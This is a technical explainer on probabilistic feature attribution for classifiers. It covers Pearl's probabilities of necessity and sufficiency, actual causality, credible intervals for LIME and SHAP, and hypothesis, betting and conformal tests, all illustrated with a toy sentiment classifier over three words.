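A set of components with a high same-decision probability makes the decision likely, but the decision might have been just as likely without those components. Courts face a similar problem when they judge whether a chemical caused someone's illness, since the person might have fallen ill anyway. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for such cases, and several groups have since applied them to classifiers.

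### Pearl's three probabilities

Let $x$ mean that a possible cause is present and $x'$ that it is absent. Let $y$ mean that the outcome occurs and $y'$ that it doesn't. A subscript marks an intervention, so $y_x$ means that the outcome would occur if someone made the cause present. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the definitions as

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

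The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a case where the cause and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, adding the cause would have produced the outcome. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, across all cases, that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

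Two of the eight possible reviews contain "excellent" and are positive. Deleting the word makes only the one without "superb" negative, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1/2. Three reviews lack "excellent" and are negative. Adding the word makes only the empty one positive, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1/3. "Excellent" changes the decision only when "superb" and "refund" are both absent. That is one of the four possible combinations of those two words, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1/4.

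All three positive reviews lack "refund", and adding it makes every one of them negative. Four reviews contain "refund", and deleting it makes three of them positive.

| Component | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| absence of "refund" | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

PNS is therefore the share of contexts in which changing the component alone switches the decision. Here it equals the Banzhaf index, but only because each word is present in half of all reviews. If "refund" were very rare, the PNS of "excellent" would rise to almost 1/2, while its Banzhaf index would stay at 1/4.

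PN is also an average over reviews. In this review, the decision would still be positive without "excellent" because of "superb", so for someone who has read the whole review, the probability that "excellent" was necessary is 0. The PN of 1/2 is correct for someone who knows only that a review contained "excellent" and that the classifier classified it as positive.

### Different quantities with the same name

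In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define the same two terms without any intervention. Their probability of sufficiency is $P(y \mid x)$, the share of reviews with the component that are positive. Their probability of necessity is $P(x \mid y)$, the share of positive reviews that have the component. They compare these with precision and recall. If someone predicts "positive" for every review that contains "excellent", half of the predictions are right (the precision), and they include two of the three positive reviews (the recall). "Excellent" has a sufficiency of 1/2, the same as its same-decision probability, and a necessity of 2/3.

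Both pairs of definitions give the absence of "refund" a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 3/4. In other cases their values differ, and the difference is largest for a common word that the classifier ignores. If "the" occurs in 99% of reviews, whatever else they contain, its necessity is 0.99 by the recall definition and 0 by Pearl's.

Recall is useful for describing how many positive decisions an explanation covers, and Watson and colleagues use it that way. Their procedure, LENS, finds the minimal sets whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, then reports the share of positive decisions that at least one of these sets covers. "Excellent" with no "refund" covers two of the three positive reviews, and "superb" with no "refund" covers the third. A user who sees only the first set and its coverage of 2/3 can tell that some positive decisions need another explanation.

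*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) adds a third definition. It counts a component as a cause if changing it changes the decision under some setting of the other components. The necessity of a component is then the probability that it is a cause, given that it and the decision both occurred. The necessity of "excellent" is 1, because in any positive review, deleting "superb" makes the decision depend on "excellent". If the other components have to keep their values, the necessity is 1/2, as under Pearl's definition.

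| Necessity according to | "excellent" | absence of "refund" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Pearl | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Watson and colleagues | 2/3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mothilal and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting necessity and sufficiency separately can reveal faults that a single score would hide. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give the example "I hate women". A good hate speech detector should give "women" a fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and a low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. A detector that gives words for a group too high a sufficiency will tend to flag harmless sentences about that group, while one that gives them too low a necessity will tend to flag sentences like "I hate oranges".

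Balkır and colleagues replace words using a language model that they trained only on neutral texts. A model trained on all texts might generate abuse around "women", and the estimates would then attribute the effect of that abuse to the word "women". Their estimates also simplify Pearl's definitions. Sufficiency, for example, is roughly the share of texts that keep the label when the word stays and other words change, which makes it a kind of same-decision probability.

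### Running the classifier twice

Pearl's probabilities compare two outcomes for the same case, only one of which happens. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug recover, as do half of those who don't. The drug may have no effect on anyone, in which case the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0. Or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill, in which case PNS is 1/2. No trial, however large, can distinguish these possibilities, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

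Data can still limit the possibilities. If no hidden factor affects both cause and outcome, Tian and Pearl show that

$$\max\big(0,\; P(y\mid x) - P(y\mid x')\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{PNS} \;\le\; \min\big(P(y\mid x),\; P(y'\mid x')\big)$$

Dividing these limits by $P(y\mid x)$ gives limits for PN, and dividing them by $P(y'\mid x')$ gives limits for PS. Suppose we know only whether each review contains "excellent" and how the classifier labeled it. If the classifier labels half of the reviews with the word positive, and a quarter of those without it, then PNS is between 1/4 and 1/2, PN is between 1/2 and 1, and PS is between 1/3 and 2/3.

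The true values are all at the lower end of their ranges because "excellent" never turns a positive review negative. This property is called monotonicity, and anyone who can assume it can calculate all three probabilities from the list. Without such assumptions, researchers work with ranges. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows these ranges using partial knowledge of what causes what.

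One can observe both outcomes for a classifier by running it on a review, deleting "excellent", and running it again with everything else unchanged. Repeating this for a sample of reviews estimates PN, PS and PNS without assuming monotonicity. If the output is partly random, as a language model's often is, both runs need to use the same random numbers.

This works because the two runs share a context. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, do not pair the runs. They look for a region where the classifier produces a certain output if and only if the input lies inside it. To score a region, they independently draw inputs from inside and outside it, then multiply the share of inside inputs that have the output by the share of outside inputs that don't. For reviews that contain "excellent", this gives $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$ instead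 of 1/4. A word that the classifier ignores would score $3/8 \times 5/8$, or about 0.23, although its true PNS is 0. The product can help compare regions, but it is not the probability that a component switches the decision.

When the outcome is a human judgement, researchers also lose the advantage of being able to run a model twice. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) look for the words that account for the ratings in beer reviews, where comments on smell and taste tend to go together. A reviewer can't rate the same beer again as if they had never noticed its smell. Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore have to assume monotonicity and no hidden common causes, and they train their model with a lower bound on a version of PNS.

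### FANS

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) aims to distinguish components that other methods score as equally unimportant. In its example, a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise, so $x_3$ has no effect. The input is $(1,1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0,0)$. Replacing any combination of components with zeros leaves the output at 0, so methods that compare these outputs give $x_1$ and $x_3$ the same score of 0, even though $x_1$ can affect the output for similar inputs.

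Their method, FANS, therefore tests other real inputs as well. It treats blanking a set of components $s$ as the cause and a change in the output as the effect. Blanking here means replacing each component in the set with its baseline value with probability 1/2. FANS estimates PS as follows:

1. Take a sample of real inputs, blank the components outside $s$, and record how much each output changes.
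2. Give an input a large weight if its output barely changed and if, outside $s$, it resembles the input to be explained. Draw a new sample according to these weights.
3. Blank $s$ in the new sample. PS is the share of outputs that change by more than a threshold.

For PN, the roles are reversed. FANS selects inputs that resemble the original on $s$ and whose output changes when $s$ is blank. It then blanks the other components instead and counts how often the output stays the same. The final score is a weighted sum, based on an identity that Pearl proved:

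$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(x,y)\,\mathrm{PN} + P(x',y')\,\mathrm{PS}$$

For "excellent" in the table above, this gives $2/8 \times 1/2 + 3/8 \times 1/3 = 1/4$.

FANS uses Pearl's names for somewhat different quantities. The cause is blanking a component, and the effect is a change in the output. The output can't change if nothing is blanked, so taking "the cause is absent" literally would give every component a PN of 1. FANS instead treats blanking the *other* components as the absence of the cause. With the empty review as the baseline and exact matches instead of weights, the only review whose classification changes when "excellent" is blanked is the one that contains no other word. Blanking the rest of that review does nothing, so PN is 1. PS is 0, because every matching review contains "superb" and stays positive without "excellent". *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) similarly compares keeping only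 the selected stretches of a time series with keeping only the others.

In 2024, FANS was compared with other methods of the time on three image datasets, using 4,000 test images from each. It had the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered faithfulness, stability and how few pixels accounted for most of the attribution. Some of the margins were small, such as 63.6 against 63.5 for Integrated Gradients on one CIFAR-10 measure. The margins were larger on some networks of linked documents. On Citeseer, for example, removing the parts FANS selected changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method.

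As expected, the components FANS selected without its PS part more often failed to preserve the prediction by themselves, and removing those it selected without its PN part changed the prediction less often. Both parts therefore contribute, although these tests measure much the same thing that FANS optimises.

### Between sufficient and necessary

Instead of combining two probabilities, one can search for a set of components that is close to being both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties by average outputs. Let $f_S$ be the average output when only the components in $S$ are known, $f_{\bar S}$ the average when only the others are known, and $f_\emptyset$ the average when nothing is known. A set is sufficient if $f_S$ is close to the original output $f(x)$, and necessary if $f_{\bar S}$ is close to $f_\emptyset$.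 The method looks for a small set that minimises

$$\alpha\,|f(x) - f_S| + (1-\alpha)\,|f_{\bar S} - f_\emptyset|$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ counts only sufficiency and $\alpha = 0$ only necessity. For the review, $f(x)$ is 1 and $f_\emptyset$ is 3/8:

| Set | Shortfall in sufficiency | Shortfall in necessity | Total for $\alpha = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/16 |
| absence of "refund" | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
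| both | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Adding "excellent" to the absence of "refund" makes the set fully sufficient but no more necessary, because "superb" is still among the known components.

The paper proves that sufficient and necessary sets must overlap under certain conditions. If they didn't, the components outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. If adding components to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, the average output for these components would have to be close to both $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$. That is impossible if "close" means within less than half the distance between the two.

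For a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, the sufficient sets contained one or two of the visible bleeds but never all of them. The necessary sets contained at least part of every bleed, which a doctor checking the network would probably find more useful. But a set can be necessary in this sense even if masking it doesn't change the decision. In one scan, masking the necessary set lowered the output to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image, so with a threshold of 0.5 the network would still report a bleed.

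A test on photographs of smiling people shows how much the replacement values matter. The mouth was the sufficient set, but it didn't count as necessary. When a generative model redrew the mouth to fit the rest of the face, it drew another smile, because the eyes and dimples still indicated a smile. The necessary set included the eyes and dimples as well as the mouth, and when the model redrew all of these, half of the new faces had no smile. The results therefore reflect which facial features occur together as much as they reflect how the classifier works.

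### When inputs cause one another

Running a classifier before and after an edit shows how the edit changes its decision, but not what it would have decided if the events that produced the input had been different. Suppose that every reviewer who decides against "excellent" writes "superb" instead. If we delete "excellent" from a review with no other words, the classifier labels it negative. If the reviewer had chosen not to write "excellent", the review would have contained "superb" and been labeled positive. The probability of necessity (PN) of "excellent" is 1/2 when we edit the text and 0 when the reviewer chooses a different word.

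*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system for explaining decisions based on inputs that affect one another. For a loan model, LEWIS estimated that an approved applicant would have had a 53% chance of rejection with a worse credit history. In principle, calculating this probability means working out which unobserved background factors fit what is known about the applicant, changing the credit history, recalculating everything that depends on it, and running the classifier. This requires equations for how the inputs affect one another in the world, and these equations are usually unknown. LEWIS assumes only a diagram of which inputs influence which, and uses past data to estimate or bound the probabilities.

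PN can also miss a cause that seems obvious. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If she had had good credit, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Her gender is clearly the reason, even though changing it alone would not alter the outcome.

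The theory of actual causality, which Pearl developed with Joseph Halpern, handles this case by holding some facts fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man and still had not failed one, she would have got the loan, so her gender is a cause. In the version now commonly used, a set of variables is an actual cause if changing their values, while holding some other variables at their actual values, changes the outcome, and if no smaller subset meets this condition. In the review, where no word influences another, the actual causes are the two counterfactual explanations: the absence of "refund", and both words of praise together.

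*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents a method that finds every actual cause of a network's decision. The method needs yes-or-no inputs and the equations that link them. In the paper's example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, above the limit of 0.5. Removing the applicant's high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so the high expenses are a cause. Removing the negative cashflow doesn't lower the score enough, because the equations then give the applicant an unsecured debt. If that debt is held at "none", removing the negative cashflow brings the score below 0.5, so the negative cashflow is a cause too.

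Each input can be changed, held fixed or left to follow its equation, which makes about 23 trillion combinations for 28 inputs. The method computes upper and lower limits on the network's output for groups of combinations. It discards a group if no combination in it can change the decision, and records a cause if every combination does. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the process on each part.

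The method finished every test with up to 28 inputs within a limit of 180 seconds. A third of the tests with 30 inputs and all of those with 34 ran out of time. Checking every combination separately worked only up to 20 inputs. Network size made little difference, so the main obstacle is the number of inputs, and photographs have far too many. Searching only for causes with at most eight variables extends the range to about 38 inputs, but only 59.4% of the causes found in the unrestricted tests were that small.

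Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to a network that selects households in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, for a second check of their benefits. Under the programme's rules, ten of the network's 20 inputs follow from the other ten. Software that ignores these rules can test impossible households, such as one with an elderly member but no "elderly or disabled" member. For the 11 kinds of household that the network flagged, the median number of causes was 23 with the rules and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the rules, 14.9% were spurious, meaning that the change in inputs no longer reversed the decision once the software recalculated the dependent inputs. Strobel and colleagues caution that this figure applies to one network and a simplified version of the rules.

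The test for spurious causes is also stricter than the definition of a cause. The definition allows the dependent inputs to keep their actual values. The negative cashflow in the loan example counts as a cause only for that reason, and it would fail the test. If all the other inputs keep their values, the calculation is the same as if they were independent, so a cause found without the rules can fail the definition only because a smaller set of inputs would be enough. The 14.9% is therefore better read as the share of changes that would not work for a real household.

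Actual causality gives only a yes-or-no answer. The degree of responsibility, an older way to grade causes, is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the one in question. These scores, which are not probabilities, are 1/2 for "excellent", because "superb" must be removed first, and 1 for the absence of "refund".

Urbaniak and colleagues instead draw at random which variables to change and which to hold fixed, and average the results. Under stated conditions, their score is positive exactly when a variable is an actual cause. The score is higher for Alice's gender than for her credit, but the order reverses if no variables are held fixed. Sampling makes the method feasible for larger models, but it can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed. The score also depends on how the analyst draws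 the variables and on a causal model fitted to data. Many such models can fit the same data equally well but give different predictions of what would have happened to Alice.

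## How certain an attribution is

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so each run gives slightly different numbers. One remedy is to report a range with each score and a probability that the range contains the true value. How reliable that probability is depends on which errors the range accounts for.

A small sample can make an attribution inaccurate. Suppose LIME turns each of the review's three components on or off with probability 1/2 and gives all the altered copies equal weight. As the number of copies grows, the coefficient for "excellent" approaches 1/4. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and that value, is about 0.05 with 100 copies and 0.005 with 10,000.

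Using more copies doesn't help if a linear function fits the classifier badly. LIME's linear function for the review gives a score of 1/2 to a review with none of the three words, but the classifier gives that review a 0. The coefficient also depends on how LIME weights the copies. It fell from 0.25 to 0.08 when LIME gave nearby copies much more weight than distant ones.

The classifier's weights are uncertain too, because slightly different training data would have produced different weights. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) also lists noise in the model's predictions as a source of uncertainty, which matters for language models whose answers to the same input vary randomly.

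### Credible intervals for LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turn LIME's regression into a Bayesian one. They assume that the classifier's output for an altered copy $z$ is a linear function plus an error:

$$f(z) = \phi\cdot z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ contains LIME's coefficients and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the copy, so the linear function has to fit copies close to the input most closely. The prior, which describes what one believes before running the classifier, is

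$$\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0, \sigma_0^2)$$

Each coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative, and large errors go with large uncertainty about the coefficients. Slack and colleagues set $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ to a millionth, so that the prior says almost nothing about the size of the errors. Let $Z$ have one row per copy, $W$ have the weights on its diagonal, and $y$ contain the classifier's outputs. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

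$$\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, y \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\phi, \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top W y$$

The posterior mean $\hat\phi$ equals the ordinary LIME coefficients with LIME's weights and the KernelSHAP scores with KernelSHAP's weights. The two Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, therefore keep the original scores and add a 95% credible interval to each.

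The interval for "excellent" runs from about 0.15 to 0.35 with 100 copies of the review, and from 0.24 to 0.26 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude 0.08, the coefficient that LIME gives when it weights nearby copies more heavily, because they account only for sampling error and not for the choice of weights.

The model has a term for bad fit, $\varepsilon$. The review classifier has no randomness, so $\varepsilon$ consists entirely of the gap between the classifier and the linear function. Slack and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by the probability density of $\varepsilon$ at zero. They write this as $P(\varepsilon = 0)$, although it is not a probability. For the review, the density is about 1.6.

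In a test, intervals computed from 100 copies were meant to contain the score from 10,000 copies 95% of the time. Across two tabular datasets and several classes of images, they did so between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME, and between 87.9% and 98.4% for BayesSHAP. So the intervals describe sampling error fairly well. But the score from 10,000 copies came from the same explainer with the same weights, so the test could not have revealed a linear function that fits badly.

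The most practical result is a formula for how many more copies to run. After a first batch of $S$ copies with average weight $\bar\pi$ and mean squared error $s^2$, the number still needed is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2} - S$$

Here $W$ is the desired half-width of the interval, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the review, $s^2 = 1/16$. After 100 copies, an interval of ±0.05 needs about 284 more, and an interval of ±0.01 needs about 9,500 more. At the strictest setting, the estimates for images of the digit 4 ranged from 200 to 20,000 copies. A fixed number of copies would therefore be too many for some images and far too few for others.

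### Choosing which copies to run

Some altered copies are more informative than others, so Slack and colleagues generate a pool of candidates and favour those for which the linear function's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, their quality measure stabilised after a couple of hundred runs of the classifier, compared with more than 1,000 when copies were chosen at random.

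The uncertainty of a prediction tends to be largest far from the input, where copies have small weights and add little to the fit. Chugh and colleagues correct for this in a method called EAGLE. They look for the copy that is expected to reduce the entropy of the coefficients' posterior the most, and prove that it is the one with the largest value of

$$\pi(z)\; z^\top V z$$

The factor $z^\top V z$ is large where the coefficients leave the prediction uncertain, and $\pi(z)$ is large close to the input.

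EAGLE was compared with eight other methods on six datasets, with 500 runs of the classifier per explanation. Each explanation was repeated, and the overlap between the sets of top five features was measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets that share four of their five features score 0.67.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
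| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MNIST | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

EAGLE had the highest overlap on four datasets. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear function, had a higher overlap than EAGLE on COMPAS, at 0.83. GLIME, which draws its copies close to the input, had a higher overlap than EAGLE on ImageNet, at 0.92.

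EAGLE also needed only 310 to 390 runs to shrink the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This comparison favours EAGLE, because its formula is designed to shrink the posterior. On COMPAS, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with plain LIME. LIME could run tens of thousands of random copies in the time EAGLE takes to choose 500, so EAGLE makes sense mainly when each run of the classifier is slow or expensive.

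Neither $\pi(z)$ nor $V$ depends on the classifier's outputs, so EAGLE would choose the same candidates from a given pool for any classifier and can't target places where a particular classifier behaves unexpectedly. Its theoretical guarantees also assume that the outputs are a linear function plus random noise, which isn't true even of the three-word classifier.

### The probability that a contribution is positive

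A posterior can be used to judge whether a contribution counts for or against the decision, which is simpler than estimating its size. The Shapley value of "excellent" in the review is 1/12, or 0.083. Sampling estimates this value by repeatedly drawing a random order of the components and a random review. Components before "excellent" in the order keep their real values, and later ones take their values from the random review. Each step then compares the decision when "excellent" is present with the decision when that word also comes from the random review.

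Suppose that the presence of "excellent" changes the decision from negative to positive in 4 of 48 draws and makes no difference in the other 44. The estimate is 4/48, or 0.083, with a standard error of 0.04. If the prior is flat and the posterior is roughly normal, the probability that the true contribution $\phi$ is positive is

$$P(\phi > 0) = \Phi\Big(\frac{0.083}{0.04}\Big) \approx 0.98$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a real probability of support, in the sense of confidence that the contribution is positive. It does not mean that "excellent" makes a positive decision 98% likely, or that the word accounts for 98% of the decision.

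The 98% measures certainty about the contribution's sign, not its size. With four times as many draws and the same estimate, the standard error halves and the probability rises to 99.998%, though "excellent" matters no more than before. A contribution of 0.001 would also reach 98% after about 330,000 draws with the same spread. More sampling pushes the probability towards 1 for every positive contribution and towards 0 for every negative one.

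If a contribution is exactly zero, the probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample. In a photograph with 196 irrelevant patches, about four would therefore have a probability of at least 98% by chance.

A user who cares about size can choose the smallest contribution that would matter and compute the probability of exceeding it. For "excellent", the probability that the contribution is above 0.05 is about 80%. More sampling also moves this probability toward 0 or 1, but here the result indicates whether the contribution is large enough to matter.

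### When the model itself is uncertain

More samples from a classifier can't show what a different training set would have produced. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, work out this kind of uncertainty, starting with a linear model. Its attribution for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, the weight times the distance from the baseline. If the training data give the weight a normal posterior with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}$, then the attribution has the posterior

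$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i(x_i - x'_i),\; \Sigma_{ii}(x_i - x'_i)^2\big)$$

Suppose that each \$1,000 of income adds an estimated 0.02 to a loan score, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Income then has an attribution of 0.2 ± 0.1 for an applicant who earns \$10,000 more than the baseline, and 1.0 ± 0.5 for one who earns \$50,000 more. The probability that the attribution is positive is about 98% for both applicants, because the attribution and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance from the baseline. At the baseline, the attribution is 0 with no uncertainty, even if the weight is very uncertain.

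Butler and colleagues prove a similar result for Gaussian processes, which are models that give a probability distribution over functions. Integrated Gradients attributions for these models also follow normal distributions, which often have exact formulas. Intervals based on these distributions don't apply to an explanation of one model already in use, because its weights are fixed.

Even an exact explanation can be a poor guide to similar cases. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake and the same diagnosis from a classifier. The boundary between the classes twists sharply nearby, so cholesterol is the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other. BayesLIME can still give a narrow interval for both.

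Hill and colleagues predict a new input's explanation from the known explanations of similar inputs. They treat two inputs as less similar when the path between them along the decision boundary is longer, as it is when the boundary bends. The variance of the prediction reflects both the shape of the boundary and the explainer's sampling error. A high variance means that the explanation may not apply to similar inputs, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong for this one.

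### Testing one prediction

To judge whether an effect could be due to chance, statisticians usually start with a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect. They then compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, apply this to a single prediction. A trained network's output usually changes at least slightly when any input changes, so "this feature has no effect" would be false for almost every feature. Their null hypothesis is instead that the output looks like a typical output with the feature redrawn from a replacement distribution and the other features fixed. The test has three steps:

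1. Run the classifier on the real input and record the output $t$.
2. Redraw the feature $K$ times, and record the outputs $\tilde t_1, \dots, \tilde t_K$.
3. Count how many of these are at least as large as $t$, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t_k \ge t\}}{K+1}$$

In the review, redrawing "excellent" never changes the output, so its p-value is 1. Redrawing whether "refund" appears leaves the word absent half the time, so the p-value for its absence is about 0.5. Adding "refund" always reverses the decision, but more redraws would not make this result significant, because the test measures how surprising the output is and this output occurs in half of all redraws.

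Testing many features produces false positives. Even if none of 1,000 pixels matters, about 50 will have p-values below 0.05. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features for which the null hypothesis is true. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

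Hundreds of redraws per word take too long with a large language model, so Burns and colleagues also offer a test that redraws each feature only once. If the null hypothesis is true, the output is as likely to rise as to fall, so the number of large rises estimates how many of the large falls are due to chance. The guarantee on the false discovery rate requires independence, which words and pixels lack, but in simulations with a target of 20% the rate never exceeded 21.2%. The tests' power varied much more. Both found over 90% of the important features for a neural network with independent features, but for a model whose output jumps between values, with correlated features, the test with repeated redraws found none and the single-redraw test found at most 2.5%.

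The faster test was applied to 1,000 film reviews and a classifier based on BERT. It selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible", "pleased" and "disappointed". On photographs, some strange selections came from bad replacements, so a small p-value can reflect a fault in the replacement distribution. In a picture of an airship, for example, the test selected a patch of empty sky because the software that filled the gap had drawn something unrealistic there.

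### What a p-value does not measure

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a component is irrelevant. It differs from the probability that the component is irrelevant given the data, which also depends on the base rate of irrelevant components. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 words are irrelevant, and that a test at the 5% level finds 80 of the 100 relevant ones. The test also selects about 45 irrelevant words, so about 36% of the selected words are irrelevant, even though each has a p-value of at most 0.05. A BayesLIME posterior doesn't give the probability of irrelevance either, because a continuous distribution assigns a probability of zero to a contribution of exactly zero.

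A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect either. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, show this by connecting tests to Shapley values. For each set of known components that a Shapley value averages over, their null hypothesis is that the output has the same distribution whether or not component $j$ is also known. They compare one output with $j$ known against many with $j$ unknown. If $\gamma$ is the average difference between the two and the number of comparisons is large, the expected p-value satisfies

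$$p \le 1 - \gamma, \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \ge \gamma^2 \;\text{ if } \gamma < 0$$

When both words of praise are known, learning that "refund" is absent raises the chance of a positive decision from 1/2 to 1, so $\gamma = 1/2$. The expected p-value is also 1/2, which equals the upper limit. Expecting significance at the 5% level from the contribution alone requires $\gamma > 0.95$. Contributions between −0.22 and 0.95 support no conclusion, and this range includes almost every contribution in practice.

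For a whole Shapley value $\phi_j$, the upper limit is $2(1-\phi_j)$. This is 1.83 for "excellent" and 1.08 for the absence of "refund". Both are above 1, so the limit rules nothing out.

The test becomes far more sensitive if each result is an average of several outputs. With averages of ten outputs and 99 comparisons, the p-value for the absence of "refund" drops from about 0.5 to about 0.01. As the number of outputs per average grows, every positive contribution, however tiny, eventually gets the smallest possible p-value, $1/(K+1)$. The p-value then shows only the contribution's sign, as the posterior probability did.

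### Tests by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, replace p-values with a game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in every round. If $v_t$ is the fraction of wealth at stake and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, which lies between −1 and 1, the wealth becomes

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t\kappa_t)$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff is 0, and the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level once the wealth reaches 20. The bettor can check after every round and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

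Suppose the payoff is 1 if knowing the component raises the output in that round, −1 if it lowers the output, and 0 otherwise. When the component is the absence of "refund" and both words of praise are known, the bettor wins in half of the rounds and never loses. A bettor who stakes half of their wealth each round needs eight wins, which take about 16 rounds. When the component is "excellent" and no other words are known, the output rises in 5/16 of rounds and falls in 3/16. Even with the best fixed stake, a quarter of their wealth, the bettor needs about 190 rounds.

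Teneggi and Sulam rank components by how many rounds the test takes to reject, with fewer rounds meaning greater importance. They tested concepts such as "stripes" in image models, rather than pixels, because a few concepts are much easier to redraw realistically. The ranking still doesn't separate the size of a component's effect from its consistency. With the payoff above, the test rejects as quickly for a component that always raises the output by 0.001 as for one that always raises it by 0.9.

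Betting makes false discoveries easier to control, because the guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other. With 20 concepts and a target rate of 5%, the first rejected concept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133.

### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, attach a probability, rather than a score, to a set of pixels. They use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases. For each image in a calibration set, they find the highest score threshold that preserves the original class when they keep only the pixels above it and set the rest to a baseline value. They then choose one threshold that is low enough for about 95% of these images, and keep the pixels that score above it in each new image.

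The stated guarantee is that the kept pixels preserve the classifier's decision with at least 95% probability, provided that the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. This probability is an average over images, so the kept pixels might preserve the decision for nearly all photographs of dogs but fail to do so for most photographs of one rare breed.

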